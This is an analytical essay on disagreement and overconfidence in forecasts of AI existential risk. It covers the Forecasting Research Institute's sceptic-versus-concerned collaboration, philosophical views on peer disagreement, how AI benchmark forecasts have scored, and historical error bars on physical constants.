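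Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Time | Median | Mean | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
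| Sceptics | End | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned | End | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to about 170. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but argument accounted for little of this. Three of the six said that governments and the public had responded to AI better than they expected in the months after GPT-4's release. Only one gave a reason that sounds like a point from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more raised an estimate only to correct a typing error.

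At the end, the most worried sceptic's estimate was 2%, which was close to the 2.4% given by the least worried member of the concerned group but 20,000 times as high as the lowest estimate among the sceptics. So the labels describe a difference between typical members, and a few people on each side gave estimates closer to an opponent's than to those of some allies.

Rosenberg and colleagues' choice of participants limits what the study can show about debate in general. The sceptics had already been through four months of the tournament and still put the risk below 1%, so the researchers had in effect selected people whom argument had failed to persuade. A random group might change their estimates more. But the study is good evidence about the people who hold the two positions most firmly, and whose estimates define the public dispute.

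### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues looked at four explanations for the gap. The two sides might have misunderstood each other, disagreed about what would happen by 2030, disagreed about what would happen later, or had differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues tested understanding by asking everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Both groups gave similar lists. They wrote that sceptics think extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing every human is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. They wrote that concerned people point to fast progress, the difficulty of making AI systems want what their designers intend, and commercial pressure to be careless. The researchers call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding isn't the main cause of the disagreement.

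Each side's summary of the other's arguments left something out. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that the concerned group had argued that survival also requires many things to go right, and that no sceptic had listed this. The concerned group's summary did not clearly include the sceptics' claim that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough. Both omissions matter because they concern where a forecaster should start. The sensible starting estimate is low if extinction needs a long chain of events, and high if survival does. A person can therefore repeat most of an opponent's arguments accurately and still miss the one that sets the opponent's starting estimate.

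Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Three of the 11 concerned participants and one of the 11 sceptics said they were dissatisfied with the opposing group.

### Why no question about 2030 closes the gap

If the two sides disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030, finding out what happens by then should narrow their disagreement. The researchers and participants proposed about 250 questions and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the existential risk if it did. The researchers then calculated each participant's implied estimate of the risk if it didn't.

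The most useful question was whether METR, or an organisation like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can make plans for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues explain its value through Blake and Yael, their names for the pair of opponents on whom it had the median effect.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
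|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Existential risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Existential risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If the answer is yes, the two will disagree more than they do now, because Yael will be much more worried and Blake hardly more. They will disagree less only if the answer is no and Yael becomes less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues combined Yael's and Blake's probabilities of a yes into 22%, using the geometric mean of odds (where odds are p divided by 1 minus p). Weighting the gap after a yes by 22% and the gap after a no by 78% gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than now. The researchers' own measure of disagreement, which uses logarithms, gives a reduction of 5.35%, or 1.2 points.

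Even that small reduction depends on whose forecast of the answer is right. Under Yael's forecast of 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, the same as today. Under Blake's 15%, it is 20.9. If Yael expected the evidence to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it now. The same reasoning applies to Blake, so each can expect only the other to move closer.

Someone with a low estimate of the risk can also expect large increases in it only rarely. At 0.1%, for example, they can give at most a 10% chance to later reaching 1%. The median sceptic said that a yes on the METR question would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, but gave a yes only a 1% chance. If the answer were yes, the median concerned participant would be at 25%, still 25 times the median sceptic's estimate.

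The other questions did no better at narrowing the gap. The researchers didn't ask what people would think if several events happened together, so the effects can't be added up. A few questions would widen the gap. The one expected to widen it most was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs.

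The sceptics' most informative question was whether, in 2030, the tournament's median superforecaster would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. So the best evidence for each group was a change of mind among people like themselves. Cowen and Hanson's account of people who trust their own judgement too much seems to apply to these groups too. One sceptic complained that the concerned group spent too much time with like-minded people, yet the sceptics gave the most weight to the opinions of other superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues think a more charitable explanation is more likely. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something important. But each side still has a reason to trust its own people that the other side doesn't accept.

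### The same dangers on a different timetable

Expectations for the period after 2030 explained more of the gap. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, and three of the 11 sceptics said never.

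The two groups gave nearly equal total probabilities over a thousand years for a wider set of bad outcomes, from a severe fall in wellbeing to extinction. Their medians for separate periods show that they distribute this risk differently over time.

| Period in which a bad outcome first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
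| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median, but the two groups still clearly differ on timing. The concerned group thought the danger would mostly be over if humanity got through this century, while the sceptics thought most of it would come later.

The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay between capable AI and AI in control. Some important tasks may still need humans long after AI can do most of the others, as has happened with driverless cars. Robots may lag behind software, and an AI would need physical abilities to gain power over the physical world. Societies may also choose not to use the AI they have built. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

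The two groups disagreed most about whether AI would intentionally cause human extinction before 2100. The median concerned participant put the chance at 12% and the median sceptic at 0.02%, a ratio of 600. For extinction caused by people misusing AI, the figures were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of 17. The sceptics were slightly more worried about misuse causing a large fall in wellbeing, at 4% against 2%. They therefore doubt that an AI will acquire a goal that involves killing everyone, or that it could succeed within decades, but they are not especially relaxed about technology or human behaviour.

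Agreeing on the facts may not end the disagreement, because participants would interpret some facts, such as rapid economic growth, in opposite ways. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Participants within each group also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, because very capable AI is dangerous. Eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, because AI that people can use so profitably is probably under control. The other four thought it would make no difference.

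### Where the two sides start from

The last explanation was a difference in outlook that goes beyond AI. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group tended to start from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

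Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about how to interpret this last difference. One argued that it counts as a difference in outlook only if the concerned group also trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they do so only for AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold. Another replied that the difference follows from the positions themselves, because anyone predicting an unprecedented event has to explain why the future will differ from the past, while anyone predicting that things will go on as before can point to the record.

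A third reader accepted that explanation but thought it didn't help the concerned group, because their case depends on long arguments about the future, which are usually wrong. He added that an argument that doesn't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough to be an exception. He also thought the concerned group had more reason to deceive themselves, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history. His point about records is the stronger one, since one can find such motives on both sides. A superforecaster's reputation, for example, rests on a cautious method that an AI catastrophe would discredit. But the records are for questions about the next year or two, and the two sides also dispute whether those records are relevant to 2100.

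Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that personality may also contribute to the disagreement. The sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. If such differences affect the estimates, part of the gap comes from traits of the forecasters that have no bearing on AI.

### How much weight people give to others' estimates

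People give too little weight to other people's opinions even when nothing important is at stake. In experiments published in 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked participants to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them another person's estimates, and let them revise their own. Participants moved much less than halfway towards the other person's estimates. In studies of this kind, people typically move about 30% of the way. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested that this happens because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for someone else's.

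Giving one's own estimate 70% of the weight, the average, would be a mild fault if everyone did exactly that. Suppose two people are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, with an average squared error of 100 each. Splitting the difference cuts the error to 50, and giving one's own estimate 70% of the weight cuts it to 58, which is most of the available gain. But Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in 2009 that people often keep their own estimate unchanged, sometimes split the difference, and sometimes switch to the other person's estimate entirely. If 60% of people split the difference and 40% ignore the advice, the average weight is still 70%, but the average squared error is 70, so most of the harm comes from people who don't move at all.

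The participants in the adversarial collaboration moved less than people in these experiments, at least on a scale suited to small probabilities. In log-odds (the logarithm of p divided by 1 minus p), the concerned group's median moved 5% of the way towards the sceptics' median, which moved 3% of the way towards the concerned group's. In percentage points, the concerned group moved 20% of the way, which is closer to the usual figure, and the sceptics moved less than 0.1%. Some of this movement was due to news.

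Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation doesn't fit the collaboration well, since participants spent weeks hearing the other side's reasons and could repeat most of them. But the experiments differ from a debate about AI in ways that could justify some of the stubbornness. People in the experiments saw a new estimate from a stranger who was probably about as good at history as they were, so moving halfway towards it was close to the best policy. The sceptics had known since the tournament that experts gave higher numbers, and may already have allowed for it. They also had grounds, good or bad, for thinking the other side was less reliable. The experiments therefore show that people tend to give too little weight to others' opinions, but not how much of a 170-fold gap comes from that tendency.

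### Whether peers should split the difference

Philosophers have asked what someone should do when an epistemic peer disagrees with them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you remember that the piano in your childhood home was in the living room, and your sister remembers it in the den. She is as intelligent and honest as you are, and her memory is as good. It is hard to see why you should trust your memory over hers just because it is yours.

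Adam Elga and David Christensen defend versions of the view that a peer's opinion deserves the same weight as one's own. If participants had followed this view at the end of the collaboration, both medians would have moved a long way, but it isn't obvious where to. The simple average of 0.12% and 20% is 10%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. A sceptic would have had to multiply their estimate by 84 under the first method or 14 under the second, and a concerned participant would have had to divide theirs by 2 or 12. The typical participant did not come close to revising their estimate this much.

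Participants could defend themselves by denying that their opponents were peers. Elga himself argued that in large, tangled disputes people usually disagree about so many related questions that neither side regards the other as equally reliable. This describes the AI debate well. A sceptic who thinks the concerned are wrong about timing, the goals AI systems will have, and how society will respond has many reasons to trust them less, but all of those reasons are part of the disagreement. Christensen holds that one should judge another person's reliability on grounds independent of the disputed reasoning. On such grounds the groups look fairly evenly matched. The superforecasters had better records, the experts knew more about the subject, and the two groups were about equally accurate on the tournament's early questions about the near future. By Christensen's standard, most participants should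 have moved much further than they did.

Thomas Kelly objects that equal weight ignores the evidence people started with. On his total evidence view, a reasonable belief depends on everything one knows, including the original arguments and the fact that a peer disagrees. If your sister misread a photograph of the living room that you read correctly, the photograph still supports you, and you needn't move halfway toward her view. This gives less protection to someone forecasting AI extinction, because the evidence consists of analogies, trends and chains of argument that both sides have seen and judged differently. When direct evidence is this hard to read, the opinions of other well-informed people make up a larger share of the total. The view also gives forecasters no way to tell whether they have judged the arguments correctly.

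Kelly's view gives people with the lowest estimates more reason to revise them. A concerned participant at 20% can admit that the arguments are uncertain without changing much, because 20% already reflects a lot of doubt. A sceptic's estimate of one in a million is justified only if the arguments for danger are almost certainly wrong, which many informed people dispute. If there is even a 1% chance that the concerned group is right to say 20%, the sceptic's estimate should be at least 0.2%. The sceptics' median of 0.12% is close to that, so this reasoning mostly affects people well below the median.

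### Whether a different prior is an excuse

Some philosophers think reasonable people can start from different priors and so draw different conclusions from the same evidence. This is the most natural reading of the adversarial collaboration. The two groups understood each other's main arguments but kept different starting points. One started from the expectation that change is slow, and the other from what has happened to less intelligent species. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to them because it assumes shared priors, and neither group need have made a mistake in reasoning from its starting point.

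Different priors can explain why rational forecasters disagree, but they give no one, including the forecasters themselves, a reason to think a particular forecast is accurate. If one group gave 0.12% to every danger on a long list and another gave 20%, the two groups couldn't both be calibrated, however carefully their members had updated.

Cowen and Hanson argue that people should also ask where their priors came from. Suppose Mary concludes that, by chance, she could just as easily have had John's prior and he hers, and that the cause had nothing to do with the question they are arguing about. Then she has no reason to prefer her own prior, just as she would have no reason to keep a belief she knew came from a sudden fault in her memory.

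A superforecaster who expects slow change because she has scored hundreds of forecasts and found that dramatic ones usually fail has reason to keep that expectation, to the extent that those forecasts resemble this one. She has no such reason if the expectation comes from her temperament. An AI safety researcher who reached the comparison with extinct species by studying extinctions has better grounds for it than one who picked it up from friends. The tournament's experts were far more likely than its superforecasters to have attended effective altruism meetups, so some of them probably picked it up that way. Superforecasters also learn their habits from each other and from a scoring system that rarely includes upheavals.

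The two sides then disagree about which starting point has the better record, and neither record fits the case well. The expectation of slow change has passed many tests, but nearly all of them covered only a year or two. Humans have driven many species to extinction, but no species has ever built the more intelligent one that replaced it. Forecasts about AI that resolve within a few years can show which group better understands the pace of the technology. They will be much weaker evidence about who is right on extinction, because the median concerned participant doesn't expect AI to displace humans until 2045 and could get every short-range forecast before then wrong and still be right about what comes after.

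## How the groups' AI forecasts have scored so far

By 2026 some of the short-range forecasts could be scored. If one group had done much better than the other on questions about AI, its members would have earned more trust on the subject. Where forecasters gave intervals, counting how many contained the outcome is a direct test of overprecision, whereas disagreement is only indirect evidence of it.

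### The tournament's first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Those 38 covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of superforecasters with that of experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in that comparison were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

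The two groups' similar scores make both look better than they were. The typical individual failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing changes and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and almost everybody does well on those. A forecaster who gave such an event a 1% chance has a Brier score of 0.0001, and one who gave it 3% has 0.0009, so these questions produce similar scores however well the forecasters understand AI. Combining people's forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing between the groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individuals were.

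The groups did differ on AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four questions. MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics contests, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
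| Best AI score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The averages cover only these four questions, not the other indicators of AI progress among the 38. On each, the experts gave between two and four times as much probability to the actual outcome. Multiplying those ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that treats the questions as unrelated, when all four depended on how fast language models would improve. If they count as a single question, the evidence favours the experts by about 3 to 1.

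The same figures allow a rough check on overprecision. If they are probabilities of reaching the achieved result or better, any result given less than 10% lies above the top of an 80% interval. A superforecaster whose forecasts matched the superforecasters' figures would have missed on three of the four questions, and an expert whose forecasts matched the experts' figures would have missed on one. A calibrated person would miss three or more of four unrelated intervals about 3% of the time, but these four questions are related.

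Experts were less wrong than superforecasters about AI but more wrong about climate technology. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, so some of their success on AI may come from a general optimism about the technology they study.

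### Other forecasts of the same benchmarks

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid people on the site Hypermind to forecast AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The first round went badly, according to Ajeya Cotra's *Language models surprised us* (2023). For June 2022 the forecasters expected a best score of about 13% on MATH and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 68%.

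The miss on MATH was partly bad luck. The paper with the 50% result came out one day before the deadline, and the best published score until then was about 7%. If the paper had come out two days later, the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic. In 2021, Steinhardt himself had expected even less progress on MATH than they did, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected less progress than he did.

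Forecasts improved in the next round. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd forecast on Metaculus did about as well or slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU again, with the outcome far outside their range. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself at the top, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind, though he was judging his own forecasts and had only two benchmarks to go by. One participant recalled that an earlier version of Hypermind's form limited how wide a distribution anyone could enter, which may explain some of that group's overprecision.

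Steinhardt also concluded that the experts might be overconfident in the tails. His median for MATH in 2024 was almost the same as theirs, 80.7% against 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. A year later, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that the MATH score would pass the experts' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that the MMLU score would. The experts' own forecasts implied a 5% chance for each. The experts' intervals were narrower than the superforecasters', but the experts did better than the superforecasters because their central estimates were higher.

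The institute's later scoring softens this criticism. Both groups assigned a probability of more than 5% to the scores models achieved on MATH and MMLU, which suggests neither result fell beyond the 95th percentile of the groups' combined forecasts. Metaculus had overstated how far off the forecasts would be.

### Whether the truth fell inside people's own intervals

The most direct evidence on overprecision comes from a survey in which the website AI Digest asked people to forecast what would happen in AI during 2025. AI Digest recruited its 421 respondents mainly through X and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Respondents could add an 80%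 interval to each forecast, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the share of those intervals that contained the outcome.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
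| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

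Overall, about 702 of the 906 intervals (77%) contained the outcome, close to the 80% the respondents claimed. The share was 81% on the five benchmarks and 65% on revenue and public concern.

This is much better than the result for Carlini's readers, whose intervals were so scattered that at least half had to miss. But only 35% to 39% of the people who answered each question gave a valid interval, and they may have been the more careful ones. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing, and the 85.8% may reflect the older figure. The poor result on revenue is weak evidence of poor calibration, because a well-calibrated group whose members share errors could have 42% of its intervals miss on up to 47% of questions. The overall average is stronger evidence, and it suggests that people who follow AI closely can state their uncertainty about the next year fairly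 well, at least on benchmarks.

Even a benchmark with a published score can be unreliable. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems were the reason. But in February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, enough to make scores much above 84% hard to reach. So the forecasters may have judged the models correctly but failed to account for the faulty tests.

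Crowd forecasts from a few years earlier were weaker. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, studied 69 resolved questions from a set that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. The crowd narrowly beat a forecast that spread probability evenly over the whole range. When the crowd overestimated progress, the outcome was more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If the crowd were calibrated, the second range would contain four times as many outcomes as the first, so this looks like overprecision, at least at the low end. However, a statistical test across all 69 questions found no departure from calibration, though a test on so few questions would miss a moderate one.

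### Forecasts made since late 2025

The LEAP panelists' record is much shorter, but the early results are similar to the tournament's. In LEAP's fourth wave, between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* points out that the 2026 question can now only resolve at 33% or higher.

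A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, which puts the size of that miss in proportion. When the panelists answered, the four best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 later solved five. The median forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, so the experts were wrong by about three. On a test this small, one model's lucky result can make a sensible forecast look badly wrong, but the small number of problems doesn't explain why the experts expected the next three solutions to take until 2030.

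In Wave 8, the institute asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured on METR's scale by how long the task takes a human. The best system managed 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That exceeded the public's median forecast and was within 25 minutes of the other two.

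This forecast isn't due until the end of the year, but it was lower than a simple extension of the trend. The forecast rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that this measure doubles every 4.2 months, which would give about 6 hours by December.

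The AI Digest survey's pooled median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but this success was fragile because it combined forecasts made a few weeks apart that erred in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% below the final result before that announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Progress then accelerated again. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark's hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version 14 months later.

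### What company leaders predicted

Leaders of AI companies make many predictions, but few can be scored. Sam Altman has said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars would appear "pretty soon", which has no deadline. The economist Tyler Cowen, who was interviewing him, offered a more specific prediction, that two or three people would run a billion-dollar company in about two and a half years. Altman agreed and thought AI could manage it sooner. That deadline hasn't passed. The LEAP panelists forecast something harder, the existence of three companies with at most five employees each and valuations of $10 billion. The median in every group was a 5% chance by the end of 2027, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032.

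In January 2025, Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. He said it would take a year or a year and a half. The problem turned out to concern the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. That period ended in July 2026, and OpenAI claimed a result on Navier–Stokes in September. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) followed with hundreds more manuscripts by the same unreleased model.

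Scored strictly, Hassabis's prediction still failed, because the September claim came from another company and was two months late. But in June 2025 the president of the Clay institute had said that AI was very far from having anything serious to contribute on any of these problems. If OpenAI's work holds up, Hassabis was much closer on timing than this outside expert.

The leaders' best-known predictions are about when AI will reach or exceed human level. None of the periods they predicted has ended, so the people who gave the earliest dates have almost no resolved forecasts on the most important question. Staff with inside knowledge often can't build a record either, because what they know is confidential. One participant in both the tournament and Hypermind wrote that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result for months before the public did. Forecasts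 like his would probably have been the most accurate.

### Errors that nobody's disagreement revealed

Before the answer is known, we can see only the part of a group's error that comes from disagreement. The tournament's results show how large that part was. The calculation below treats each of the two groups as a single forecaster.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome | Share of squared error visible as disagreement |
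|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of renewable hydrogen, 2024 | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 | 2% |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, 2024 (million tonnes) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 9% |
| AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It happened | 0.1% |

For hydrogen, the two groups' forecasts were only a dollar apart, but both were $3 to $4 too low. Anyone who used that gap to estimate the uncertainty would have been badly overconfident. On the Olympiad, the experts' probability was almost four times the superforecasters', but nearly all the error was common to both groups. The members of each group also differed among themselves, so disagreement would account for a larger share of the error if the table counted individuals. That share would still leave out any error that everyone made.

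Disagreement among forecasters therefore sets a minimum on their error but no maximum. The METR question may be another example. The three groups' medians were within half an hour of each other, and if the figure is 6 hours at the end of the year, all three will be off by at least 2.5 hours.

Forecasters who read the same news and learn from the same trends can easily make the same errors. Cotra reports that researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in mid-2022 expected AI to need years before it could write a high-school history essay or answer factual questions better than an expert using a search engine. Language models did both within months. Discussion can also hide errors by bringing forecasts closer together. In the tournament, both groups finally forecast that the most expensive AI training run in 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million. A reader of Cotra's essay who checked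 the full tournament report found that the experts had started much higher and come down after the debate, while the superforecasters had risen a little. Participants argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years and that companies were cutting spending. Cotra expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025. If costs in 2030 are anywhere near that, the debate made the average forecast worse while reducing disagreement.

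The shared errors have gone in both directions. Forecasters underestimated AI progress on benchmarks in 2022 and on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2025, but the AI Digest respondents overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified. They also underestimated AI revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold. Prieto found that the Metaculus crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. A forecaster who simply assumed that AI moves faster than people think would have done well on the benchmarks but badly on many of the other questions.

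### What the scores say about long-run risk

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, uses Steinhardt's results to judge which kinds of forecaster deserve more weight over longer horizons. The tournament gives little support for doing the same with forecasts of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by short-range accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the accurate forecasters' estimates had clustered at one end of the range, that would have been some reason to move towards them.

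Long-run views also didn't distinguish good short-range forecasters from bad ones in the AI Digest survey. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected them later had +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. Chance could easily explain the difference. People with early dates did tend to forecast higher benchmark scores, for example on FrontierMath. But someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still put human-level AI decades away if they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it. Epoch AI gives this question as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil.

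People with similar near-term AI forecasts can have very different risk estimates. In the adversarial collaboration, the typical pair of opponents differed only about twofold on what AI would be able to do by 2030, but more than a hundredfold on existential risk. The tournament's two groups also disagreed more about how dangerous AGI would be than about when it would arrive. The superforecasters' poor results on AI benchmarks are a reason to think they underestimated how fast AI would progress, but they are hardly evidence about how dangerous it would be.

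The superforecasters' caution about AI may also not last. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the superforecasters in LEAP's fifth wave gave a median date of 2028 for AI overtaking top human forecasters, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, stresses that many of them thought the benchmark's design favoured machines. Even so, the superforecasters, who underestimated AI progress in 2022, no longer reliably expect slower progress than the other groups, so a correction based on their old scores could be out of date.

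More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. Neither result would settle the dispute over extinction, because the two groups disagreed about that even assuming AGI had arrived.

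## Disagreement and overconfidence in fields where the answer became known

Scientists and economists published conflicting estimates with stated uncertainty long before people began forecasting AI, and in many cases better evidence arrived later. These cases show how often a wide spread of estimates came with uncertainty ranges that were too narrow.

### Error bars on physical constants

Physicists usually report a measurement with an error bar of one standard error on each side, which should contain the true value about 68% of the time. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared old measurements and recommended values with better ones and found that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the real errors. One measure it used, the surprise index, is the share of new results more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old result.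 It should be about 2%. For 306 estimates of particle properties, it was 7%. In seven smaller sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, it ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) put the usual range at about 10% to 40%.

The error bar from a single experiment may leave out some sources of error, but the error bar on a recommended value, which a reviewer derives from many experiments, is supposed to cover them all. CCSP (2008), a draft US Climate Change Science Program report on uncertainty, notes that for about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the error bar on the recommended speed of light did not include today's value.

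Laboratories tend to state error bars that are too narrow, partly because of how they calculate them. In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, Youden (1961) explained that laboratories often repeat a measurement under controlled conditions and report how much the results vary. This reveals random variation but not errors that affect every measurement, such as those from a badly calibrated instrument. When two laboratories measured the same constant, their values almost always differed by a large multiple of their stated errors.

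An uncertainty interval, whether for a particle's mass or the arrival date of AGI, covers only the sources of error that its author thought of, and some are hard to imagine in advance. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) describes one at LEP, a particle collider near Geneva where physicists were measuring the mass of the Z boson. Current leaking from local electric railway lines was flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbing its magnetic field, and for five years nobody considered the trains as a cause.

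### The Birge ratio

Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley, set out in the late 1920s to agree on one set of constants for the whole profession. The ratio that carries his name compares how much a set of measurements scatter with how much their error bars say they should. For N measurements of one quantity,

Birge ratio = √(χ² / (N − 1))

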